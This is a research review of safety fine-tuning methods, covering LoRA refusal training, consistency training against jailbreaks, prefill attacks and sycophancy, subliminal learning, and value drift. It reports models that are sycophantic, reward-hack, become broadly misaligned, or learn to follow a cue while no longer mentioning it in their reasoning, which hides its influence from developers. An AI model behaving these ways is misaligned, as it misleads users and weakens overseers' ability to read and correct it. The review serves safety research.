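Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, make the most favourable case for low-rank updates in safety training. They trained three open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate on mathematics, science and programming. A rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original.

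Higher ranks did not improve results in the 14-billion-parameter model. Restricting the adapter to one matrix in each feed-forward block (the "up" projection) worked as well as training the whole block, and better on programming. The middle layers gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than the early or late ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only direct harmful requests, so the safety of these models against jailbreaks is unknown.

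They explain the result with a simplified linear model. Learning to refuse needs few directions and reasoning uses many, so a small update disturbs only a small share of what reasoning depends on. If $r$ is the adapter's rank, $r_s$ the rank that the safety task needs, and $d$ the effective number of directions behind the original capability, the damage to that capability is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r - r_s}{d}$$

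for any $r$ of at least $r_s$, where $C$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. If refusals need rank 1 and the developer uses rank 8, the bound is $0.7C$ for a capability spread over 10 directions and $0.07C$ for one spread over 100.

The theory predicts that LoRA should work less well when the capability to be protected is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without special reasoning training, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. This fits the prediction, but the model was also much smaller than the others, which may explain part of the failure.

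The LoRA results of Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion. LoRA followed instructions less well than full fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons in the table above. After two-stage training with LoRA, Llama's instruction-following score was 16.82, compared with 43.25 after full fine-tuning and 67.28 before safety training. On GPQA it scored 10.27%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to choose any option. It also refused 80.8% of toxic prompts, compared with 59.4% after full fine-tuning. The training probably made the model refuse or answer in the wrong form much more generally, rather than erasing its knowledge of science.

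Low rank may not be what caused LoRA's excess forgetting. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, but a hundredfold difference could easily have caused the excess forgetting. LoRA clearly did better in only one comparison, Llama with DPO, where it kept 18 more points of instruction following but lost 10 points of jailbreak resistance. These results show that LoRA doesn't automatically protect capabilities, but they don't show that low rank itself harms them.

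*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports a better outcome for refusal training with LoRA. General capability held up, and the updates were largely orthogonal to the directions that the original weights use, so a low-rank update may sometimes be orthogonal without any projection. But orthogonality to the main directions of the weights is a weaker property than the one NSPO enforces, because an input from an ordinary task can still have a component along the new directions.

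### SafeLoRA and O-LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (2024) combines low-rank updates with a chosen direction. It treats the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its pretrained base as the direction of alignment in each layer, and builds a projection from it. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's update with the projected version. *SafeMERGE* (2025) explains that the method substitutes the projected version wherever the cosine similarity between the two falls below a set threshold. Safe LoRA needs no training data and no extra training. On two Llama chat models fine-tuned on malicious or mixed data, it reduced harmful behaviour and kept most of the new task's performance.

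SafeLoRA projects updates onto the directions that alignment used, whereas OGPSA moves them away from the directions that capabilities use. SafeLoRA's projection can keep movement that reverses alignment, because it preserves movement both forwards and backwards along a direction. As a simplified example, suppose alignment moved the weights along $(1, 0)$ and fine-tuning proposes $(-2, 3)$. The projected update is $(-2, 0)$, which still undoes alignment and also drops the part that may have served the task. Real weight differences mix safety with everything else that distinguishes a chat model from a pretrained one, so the effect in practice is harder to predict. Failing to remove these reversals could be one reason SafeLoRA did poorly against emergent misalignment in the comparison by Azarbal and colleagues.

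O-LoRA comes from research on learning tasks in sequence. It gives each task its own adapter and penalizes overlap between the new adapter's directions and those of earlier ones. In LoRA's added term $BAx$, the rows of $A$ determine which input directions the adapter responds to. If an earlier adapter responds to $(1, 0)$ and a new one to $(0.6, 0.8)$, their overlap is 0.6, and the penalty pushes this towards zero during training.

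The method protects an earlier skill only to the extent that the earlier adapter's directions represent that skill. A released chat model usually has its safety training merged into all of its weights, so a provider would first have to train an adapter that represents the safety training.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed with rank-1 experiments that low rank by itself doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA for their fine-tuning, and their models still became broadly misaligned. Even their data set of the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions caused some misalignment. If a few directions are enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, a few may also be enough to make it harmful, and a limit on rank can't block the second change while allowing the first.

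## When a model is trained for safety, is it better to match its outputs or its activations?

In the most careful comparison so far, matching outputs worked much better than matching activations against jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals), and about equally well against sycophancy. A later comparison favours matching activations for sycophancy. Matching activations also usually causes fewer unnecessary refusals. These results come from consistency training, which uses the reference model as a target for better behaviour instead of only as something to preserve.

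### The same prompt with and without a cue

Consistency training pairs a clean prompt, which contains only a question or request, with a wrapped version that adds a misleading cue, such as the user favouring a wrong answer. If the model behaves well on the clean prompt, that behaviour becomes the target for the wrapped one, so nobody has to write example answers.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an existing method, matches outputs. The reference model writes an answer $y$ to the clean prompt, and training makes that answer more likely after the wrapped prompt:

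$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, applies the activation penalty across the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\,\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}};\theta) - h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}};\theta_0) \rVert^2$$

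The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest ending the two prompts share. The cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so their vectors have no natural target. Each token's vectors depend only on that token and earlier ones, so any shared text before the cue already has the same vectors in both prompts, and the cue can affect only the text after it. When the researchers tried to match every position, training became unstable. Matching only the shared ending weakens ACT against cues at the end of a prompt, because the shared ending may then be little more than a closing marker.

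A penalty that only preserves the old model compares it with the model being trained on the same prompt. Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 when a user asks directly, and 0.60 when the user disguises it. A KL penalty on the disguised prompt would hold the refusal probability at 0.60, whereas BCT pulls it towards 0.95. The preserving penalty is zero when training starts, but a consistency loss can fall only if the model changes how it handles cues such as the disguise. Neither consistency loss includes a term for ordinary prompts, so the model's behaviour on them can drift.

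### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. While Gemma 2 2B read a wrapped prompt, they replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt at every layer and token. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at a single layer gave 65%. ACT would achieve roughly 86% if it matched activations perfectly across the whole prompt. Training with ACT raised the same model to 64%, about two fifths of the possible gain, so part of ACT's weakness may be that training doesn't match the activations closely enough.

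For sycophancy, the researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong option, and tested it on MMLU. Each cell in the table shows how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer, in percent, followed by its accuracy on unmodified questions.

| Sycophancy | No training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
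| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, the methods scored within three points of each other on avoiding sycophancy. On Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, ACT hardly helped and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

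The jailbreak training data contained only requests that the model refused when they were made directly but answered when they were disguised. The first number here is the average success rate on two sets of jailbreaks. The second is the average share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, across two other sets.

| Jailbreaks | No training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
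| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 9.5 / 79.8 | 19.4 / 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | 10.5 / 81.3 | 19.1 / 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 | 57.8 / 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 14.7 / 91.2 | 47.5 / 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 5.7 / 75.5 | 38.1 / 88.3 |

BCT stopped more jailbreaks than ACT in every model. On Gemini, 5.7% of attacks succeeded after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. The test used only 191 harmless prompts, so the drop in helpfulness from ACT is within the margin of error.

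These runs don't show that ACT offers a better trade-off, because the two methods changed the models by very different amounts. Irpan and colleagues chose each method's settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and they note that some milder BCT settings caused fewer refusals. A fair test would compare ACT with a BCT run that refuses equally few harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash also did well. About 13% of attacks succeeded, and the model answered 85% of harmless requests. But in the sycophancy experiment, training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and much weaker model, lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

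ACT and BCT also changed the model in different ways. BCT training on Gemma 3 4B increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, and ACT training barely lowered the BCT loss. If the two methods were equivalent, each should have lowered the other's loss. Compared with BCT, ACT also led Gemini to explain its refusals more often, or to play along with a role-play without giving the harmful information.

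Combining BCT and ACT on Gemini gave no benefit (6.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests). The best weight for ACT was only 0.0001, so BCT's gradients may have outweighed ACT's. Irpan and colleagues had expected either that consistent activations would be too hard to train or that ACT would clearly outperform BCT because it constrains the computation more directly, but they say they were wrong.

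### Four places to match

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more targets: the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They tested five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families for sycophancy, and two for vulnerability to prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

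Lower is better in every column of their summary. Bias is how much more often a model picks an answer when the user suggests it. A bias ratio is the bias after training divided by the bias before, so 0.04 means training removed 96% of the bias. The opinion column is the share of answers that agree with the user, where 0.50 would mean no sycophancy. The last column is the rate of harmful compliance when the response's opening is prefilled, minus the rate when it isn't.

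| What training matches | Bias ratio, held-out questions | Bias ratio, MMLU | Agreement with user's opinion | Effect of prefilled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Outputs (BCT) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.00, with BCT added |
| Attention patterns | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

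The bias ratios show that matching activations can almost eliminate this form of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence that matching outputs can't do the same, because BCT seems to have worked unusually badly in this study. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT lowered the success rate of one jailbreak set, ClearHarm, from 76% to 11%, but Gautam and colleagues saw no improvement (49% before, 51% after). The two groups used different training prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Irpan's group also searched for the best learning rate for every method, while Gautam's group reports hyperparameter searches only for its two new methods.

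BCT appears to lead on opinions only because of Gemma 3 27B, where it cut agreement from 92% to 46%. ACT did better in the other four models, but agreement stayed at 74% or higher in all of them. Learning to ignore a suggested answer therefore transferred poorly to questions of opinion.

The prefill column is not a fair comparison of matching outputs and matching activations. The attacker's words come after the prompt, so they can't affect the prompt's activations, and ACT's loss had nothing to correct. The zero for feed-forward activations comes from a run that also used BCT. The BCT run itself included some training on refusals, which probably helped. An activation loss on the reply's tokens might work, but this wasn't tested.

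Their jailbreak results don't show whether matching outputs or activations works better either. The summary lists the same figures for ACT as for BCT, but according to a more detailed table, they did not run ACT on jailbreaks. Matching attention patterns lowered the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 24% in Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B.

Matching outputs had a clearer advantage in long conversations. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers 20 times in a row. On everyday requests, a judge model rated 62% of the final answers as highly distressed before training. The rate fell to 0% after BCT but rose to 90% after ACT. The clean prompt contained only the opening question, so ACT had no clean activations to match for most of the conversation, whereas BCT needs only a calm answer to imitate.

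BCT also worked against a cue that earlier training had created. Three models trained with inoculation prompting gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the inoculation prompt was used again. One pass of BCT, on at most 200 of each model's own answers, reduced that rate to nearly zero. In the same experiment, paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. The experiment didn't include an activation version, so it supports consistency training but doesn't show whether outputs or activations are the better target.

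In Gemma 3 4B, the three activation methods shifted the model's internals in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. Copying a single layer's activation from the ACT model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had followed the user's wrong suggestion. But BCT did not reduce this model's MMLU bias (0.520 before, 0.524 after), so the comparison is weak evidence about how BCT works when it succeeds.

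### Hiding a bias instead of removing it

BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue while still following it. The target answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training penalises any answer that does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested on six. On questions where the cue had switched the model to the suggested answer, responses mentioned the cue substantially less often after BCT. This matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced it.

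Their remedy, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to equalise only how often the model gives the suggested answer. If $p$ is that rate with the cue, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it, and $T$ is 1 for a response that gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

With rates of 0.40 and 0.05, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward is zero when the rates are equal. It doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue freely. Training also includes a small KL penalty.

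BCT reduced cue-following more than rate matching did on the trained cue. On the five untrained cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but rate matching did better on GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT gave no average improvement. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, although it did reduce mentions of the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B. It needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but sampled 256 responses to each.

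Some of the apparent concealment could be due to chance. Some switches to the suggested answer are only random variation between draws, and those responses have less reason to mention the cue. If BCT removes the switches caused by the cue and leaves the random ones, a smaller share of the remaining switches will mention the cue, even if the model conceals nothing. But rate matching reduced cue-following as much as BCT did on cues Llama wasn't trained on, without a significant fall in mentions, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT creates the same pressure, but they didn't test it.

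A model can also learn to ignore cues that it should use. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models on the same data with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The effect was usually large when the cue came before the answer options, as in training, but much smaller when it came after them. Tests that use only wrong cues in the trained position, as many sycophancy tests do, would miss both problems.

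### When the clean behaviour is already bad

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, good or bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had trained to misbehave. The table shows the change in the rate of each misbehaviour, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs per cell. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored. The sycophancy data were the greatest-common-divisor problems that Azarbal and colleagues had used.

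| Misbehaviour | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Only 2 of the 20 ACT runs reduced sycophancy, compared with 7 of the 20 BCT runs. Africa and Mani explain the difference from earlier results by saying that their models were already sycophantic before training, so the target answers were often sycophantic too. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example asks for a calculation and doesn't include an answer from the user for the model to agree with.

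Damage to the models may explain more of the results. After ACT and BCT, average MMLU accuracy was 28% and 26%, little better than guessing, while the five other consistency methods in the study averaged 52–53%. A model this impaired may be unable to correct a user's arithmetic or to game a test, so the large improvements are as doubtful as the increases in sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues avoided the basic risk by keeping only prompts on which the model already behaved well, but that requires the developer to recognise good behaviour first.

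### Strength and side effects

Such a collapse in capability isn't typical. In the sycophancy runs of Gautam and colleagues, MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. They also report almost unchanged scores on three other benchmarks, but those tests may have run without the trained adapters, because all eight trained versions of both Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B have the same average score as the corresponding untrained model to three decimal places.

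Adding a preserving anchor to limit side effects can weaken the training. Gautam and colleagues alternated attention matching on Gemma 3 4B with a KL penalty on ordinary instructions. Without the penalty, the bias on held-out questions fell from 0.436 to 0.023. With a little of the penalty, it fell only to 0.102, and with a lot, only to 0.279. Another option is to change where the training text comes from. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the model's response to the clean prompt to teach a student that sees the wrapped prompt. The student trains on its own outputs, which should keep it closer to its starting point.

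For jailbreaks, BCT is the better starting point because ACT lets too many attacks succeed, especially in the newer models. BCT's main drawback is unnecessary refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect developers could reduce these by mixing in harmless requests that look harmful, though they did not test this. For sycophancy, ACT is a reasonable choice when the cue comes before the question and the developer has access to the activations. If the developer also relies on reading the model's reasoning, rate matching is better supported by evidence than either method, but it requires much more compute per example.

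## Do these methods keep a model's values and preferences from shifting?

These methods can stop a model from picking up a planted preference, such as a liking for owls. Hardly anyone has tested them on contested moral and political questions, so it is unknown whether they protect a model's values more broadly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from training data that never mention it. Two kinds of penalty worked well in those studies, and both act on the model's outputs.

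### Measuring a change in values

To test whether a model's values have shifted, researchers measure how far its answers have moved rather than how many are wrong, because questions such as whether a country should admit more immigrants have no agreed answer. They classify the model's stances on contested questions, ask it for preferences such as a favourite animal, or have a judge model score its answers for a trait such as sycophancy. A model can drift on these measures and still do well on refusal tests, which have right answers, such as declining to help someone build a bomb.

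Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, built the broadest of these tests. They drew 550 questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. Drift is the change in the average probability of a stance on a topic, so if support for immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the drift is +0.30. This averaging can hide changes, because a move towards support on one question can cancel a move away from it on another.

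### When values change

Bhatia and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning to four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca. The models' values changed early in training, and the direction depended on the data. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with most of that change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. The data sets lean the same way, since 72% of the WildChat examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

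Neither data set was meant to teach values. But 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals, so part of this "value drift" is the model learning not to answer the question. In practice, the two kinds of change are harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

The researchers then trained the same models on preference data with DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that includes a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model, and SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model. On one of two standard preference data sets, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, so Bhatia and colleagues go too far in describing the drift on these data sets as minimal. Most stances did move less than that, however. The preferred and rejected answers in these data sets usually express similar values, so the training provides little signal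 for changing the model's values.

To test data that do push on values, the researchers generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one or the other. The table shows how much opposition rose when the data favoured opposing answers, averaged over the 11 topics from the published results for each.

| Data used for supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
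|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Llama 3B) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that PPO preserved values because of its KL penalty. The first row fits this explanation, but in the second row PPO moved values further than DPO did. (The paper prints identical Alpaca figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, so one set is presumably a copying error.) SimPO moved values least, even though it has no anchor. The learning rate may explain more than the choice of method, because it was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO.

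In a cleaner test, the researchers varied only the KL weight while training the Llama model with PPO. A large weight kept stances close to where they started, and a small one let them drift further. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing an anchor on contested values. The experiment covers one model and three topics, and it doesn't show how much of the intended preference learning the larger weight prevented.

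### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning gives a more controlled test. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers.
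3. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction. The student usually starts as a copy of the same model.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Continuing a list of numbers doesn't require a preference among animals, so an ideal defence could block the preference completely without hindering the task. This makes subliminal learning easier to interpret than emergent misalignment, where the flawed behaviour taught and the broader harm are closely related.

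The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system message. A Qwen student trained with its default message named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same message, but in 12.9% when tested with an empty one. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of answers.

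### Drift along one direction

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain the effect as the accumulation of many small changes. Suppose an instruction to love owls raises the probability of one number sequence from 0.010 to 0.012. They call the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, about 0.18, the preference gap. A teacher with the instruction writes such sequences more often, so the gap is positive on average over its output. A student trained on that output becomes slightly more like a model that has received the instruction, and the small changes add up along one direction.

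The evidence that small effects accumulate over many examples is stronger than the evidence that single examples have an effect. At the start of training, an example's gap was only weakly correlated with the change it caused (0.05 to 0.27). When the researchers sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. They also sorted sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher into six groups by how strongly an owl instruction would have favoured them. Students trained on the top two groups named owls about 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the other four. But a positive gap isn't sufficient, because when the teacher wrote Python code instead of numbers, the gap was positive and no preference transferred.

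### Leaving a band free

This account led Liu and colleagues to a defence called corridor regularisation. Before training, they give the original model a fixed set of questions with possible answers, some of which express the trait. They compare the answers' log-probabilities under instructions that induce the trait and under neutral ones, and from the difference they derive a weight for each answer. Applying those weights to the student's log-probabilities gives a single number, $\delta$, for how far it has drifted towards the trait. The loss is

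$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta - \tau)^2 + \max(0,\ -\tau - \delta)^2\right]$$

where $\tau$ is half the width of the corridor. Inside the corridor, training proceeds as usual. With $\tau = 0.2$ and the researchers' weight of $\lambda = 0.05$, a drift of 0.1 costs nothing, a drift of 1.2 adds 0.05 to the loss and a drift of 7.2 adds 2.45. Plain training moved Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 7.4 towards owls, so the penalty would become large well before the drift reached that level.

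Like BLOCK-EM, corridor regularisation constrains one known kind of change and leaves the rest of the model free. However, $\delta$ comes from answer probabilities rather than hidden activations, so the method is an output anchor. It uses its own anchor data, chosen to reveal a particular trait.

In Qwen, the corridor lowered the share of answers that named owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. For whales, the share fell from 48.1% to 0.3%. The size of the effect under plain training is very uncertain, because the standard deviation for whales was 29.7 points over three runs and two other tables in the paper put the owl rate at 15.4% and 19.5%. In Llama, only the owl preference clearly transferred. The corridor removed it, but accuracy on the number sequences fell by about four points.

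### The comparison with KL

Liu and colleagues compared the corridor with a KL penalty on a more serious trait. A Qwen teacher given a malicious instruction wrote the number sequences, and a judge model rated the student's answers to eight open-ended questions. In the table, the misaligned rate is the share of valid answers that the judge rated misaligned, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Task accuracy measures how well the student reproduces the number sequences, and the last column compares this accuracy with that of plain training.

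| Method | Misaligned rate (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 29.55 ± 2.44 | 99.87 | – |
| Corridor | 6.45 ± 5.25 | 99.88 | 0.0 |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.29 ± 1.08 | 99.16 | −0.7 |
| KL, weight 1.0 | 20.06 ± 3.75 | 96.36 | −3.5 |
| KL, weight 2.0 | 9.87 ± 5.24 | 91.11 | −8.8 |
| KL, weight 5.0 | 3.57 ± 3.19 | 87.55 | −12.3 |

The misaligned rates for the corridor and the two strongest KL penalties are too uncertain to rank. The corridor's advantage is in accuracy. Interpolation between the last two rows suggests that a KL penalty strong enough to match the corridor's misaligned rate would lower accuracy by 10 or 11 points.

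This drop may not matter much, because continuing a random list has no correct answer. A score of almost 100% after ten passes over the data must largely reflect memorisation, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a useful skill. The drop also suggests that the researchers computed KL on the number sequences. A fairer comparison would compute it on the questions that the corridor uses.

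One control experiment makes that comparison more important. Liu and colleagues built a second corridor from the same questions but shuffled the animal labels, so it no longer pointed towards owls. This shuffled corridor lowered the owl preference to 2.6%, almost as far as the real corridor did (2.0%), while a random direction at right angles to the owl direction left it at 13.0%. Holding the answers to animal questions roughly in place may therefore be enough, in which case an ordinary KL penalty on those questions could work about as well.

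### A KL penalty that fades

A KL penalty on the training text does better when it is strong early and then weakens. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) call this liminal training in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They use the usual loss with forward KL but lower the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, during training. In a run of three passes over the data, $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass, falls to 0.5 by the end of the second and reaches zero at the end of the third.

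The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Besides number lists, they used worked solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, written by a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal. These solutions give the student model something useful to learn. The researchers measured the preference as the probability that the student's reply began with the animal's name, averaged over 50 questions and all of training.

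| Average change from the original model, in points | Plain training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Preference, worked solutions | +3.32 | +0.85 |
| GSM8K accuracy | +23.0 | +22.2 |

The averages understate how much preferences moved, because rises and falls cancel. After plain training on number lists, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's preference for eagles rose by 51.2 points while its preference for elephants fell by 21.5. Counting rises and falls alike, its preferences for 12 animals changed by an average of 9.6 points with plain training and 0.5 with liminal training. The averages also obscure failures of liminal training. After liminal training on worked solutions, Gemma's preference for wolves still rose by 20 points, and Llama gained 7.3 points less in mathematics than it did with plain training.

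Even when the teacher had no planted favourite animal, the student's preferences fluctuated, especially for animals the student already named often. A test for value shifts therefore needs a control model trained on neutral data, as tests of emergent misalignment do.

In another experiment, the teacher solved the problems in French and the researchers tested a small Qwen student in English. Before training, the student solved 29.3% of the mathematics problems, and a language classifier labelled 5.5% of the student's answers as French.

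| KL schedule | Answers in French (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Liminal training | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

Applying the penalty only during the first pass gave the best balance. The French rates are averages over the whole run, so a penalty that started in the last pass would have a high average even if it had removed French by the end. The late penalty's low accuracy is a clearer disadvantage.

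The early penalty was enough here, as it was for ProCon's warm-up version. But when Soligo and Turner removed their KL penalty, their models reverted to broad misalignment. The difference may again be how strongly the data push the model to change, since number lists carry only a weak signal of a preference. French solutions carry a stronger signal, but the student can learn the mathematics without adopting the language. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. They also could not reliably transmit misalignment, so their results provide no evidence about safety-relevant traits.

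### From owls to values

These experiments show that a penalty can block an unwanted preference while a model learns something else, but they are weak evidence about values in general. Subliminal transfer depends on a faint signal that usually requires a teacher and student built from the same model, and in open models it also required LoRA. Bhatia and colleagues instead trained all the weights on text that often took a position openly, and the stances they measured shifted. A defence that filters out a faint signal may be much less effective against an explicit one. The French experiment is closer to that case, but a choice of language is much easier to detect and to separate from the task than a view on immigration.

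Like BLOCK-EM, the corridor also requires someone to name the trait first. Liu and colleagues controlled two traits at once, but protecting a model's values would require a set of questions for every topic on which those values might shift. Liminal training is a more natural candidate for limiting drift that nobody has predicted.

No published study appears to have tested whether anchoring preserves a model's answers to a broad value survey. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses 594 descriptions of ten basic human values, including security, tradition and benevolence, but it aims to train models towards a chosen value. None of the defences tested on planted preferences here penalised changes in hidden activations, so there is no basis yet for anchoring activations rather than outputs when the aim is to preserve values. A direct test would fine-tune a finished chat model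 on ordinary customer data with each kind of penalty, then compare the resulting models' stances on questions like those of Bhatia and colleagues at equal task performance. It should start from a chat model because a developer has not chosen to keep a pretrained model's stances.

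## Why can a model become unsafe while its activations barely move?

Penalising changes to all of a model's activations relies on the assumption that small internal changes will leave its behaviour much the same. This can fail because behaviour depends on the direction in which the activations move as well as how far they move. Lu and colleagues tested this assumption and found that a model could become far more harmful while its distance from the reference model stayed level. Their defence still anchors activations, but only at the last point before the model outputs a word, and only on a few harmful prompts.

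### Distance and direction

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and start at $(0, 0)$. Let the log-odds of refusing a harmful request (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of complying) be $3 + 4x$. At the starting point, the model refuses with probability 0.95.

- If training moves the activations to $(0, 10)$, the squared distance is 100 and the refusal probability is still 0.95.
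- If training moves them to $(-1, 0)$, the squared distance is only 1, but the refusal probability falls to 0.27.

The activations can also keep moving without getting further from where they started. The points $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ both lie at distance 1 from the origin, which represents the reference model. If a model moves from the first point to the second along the circle, its refusal rate falls from 95% to 27% while its distance from the reference model stays the same. Real activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, so there are far more ways to move without changing that distance.

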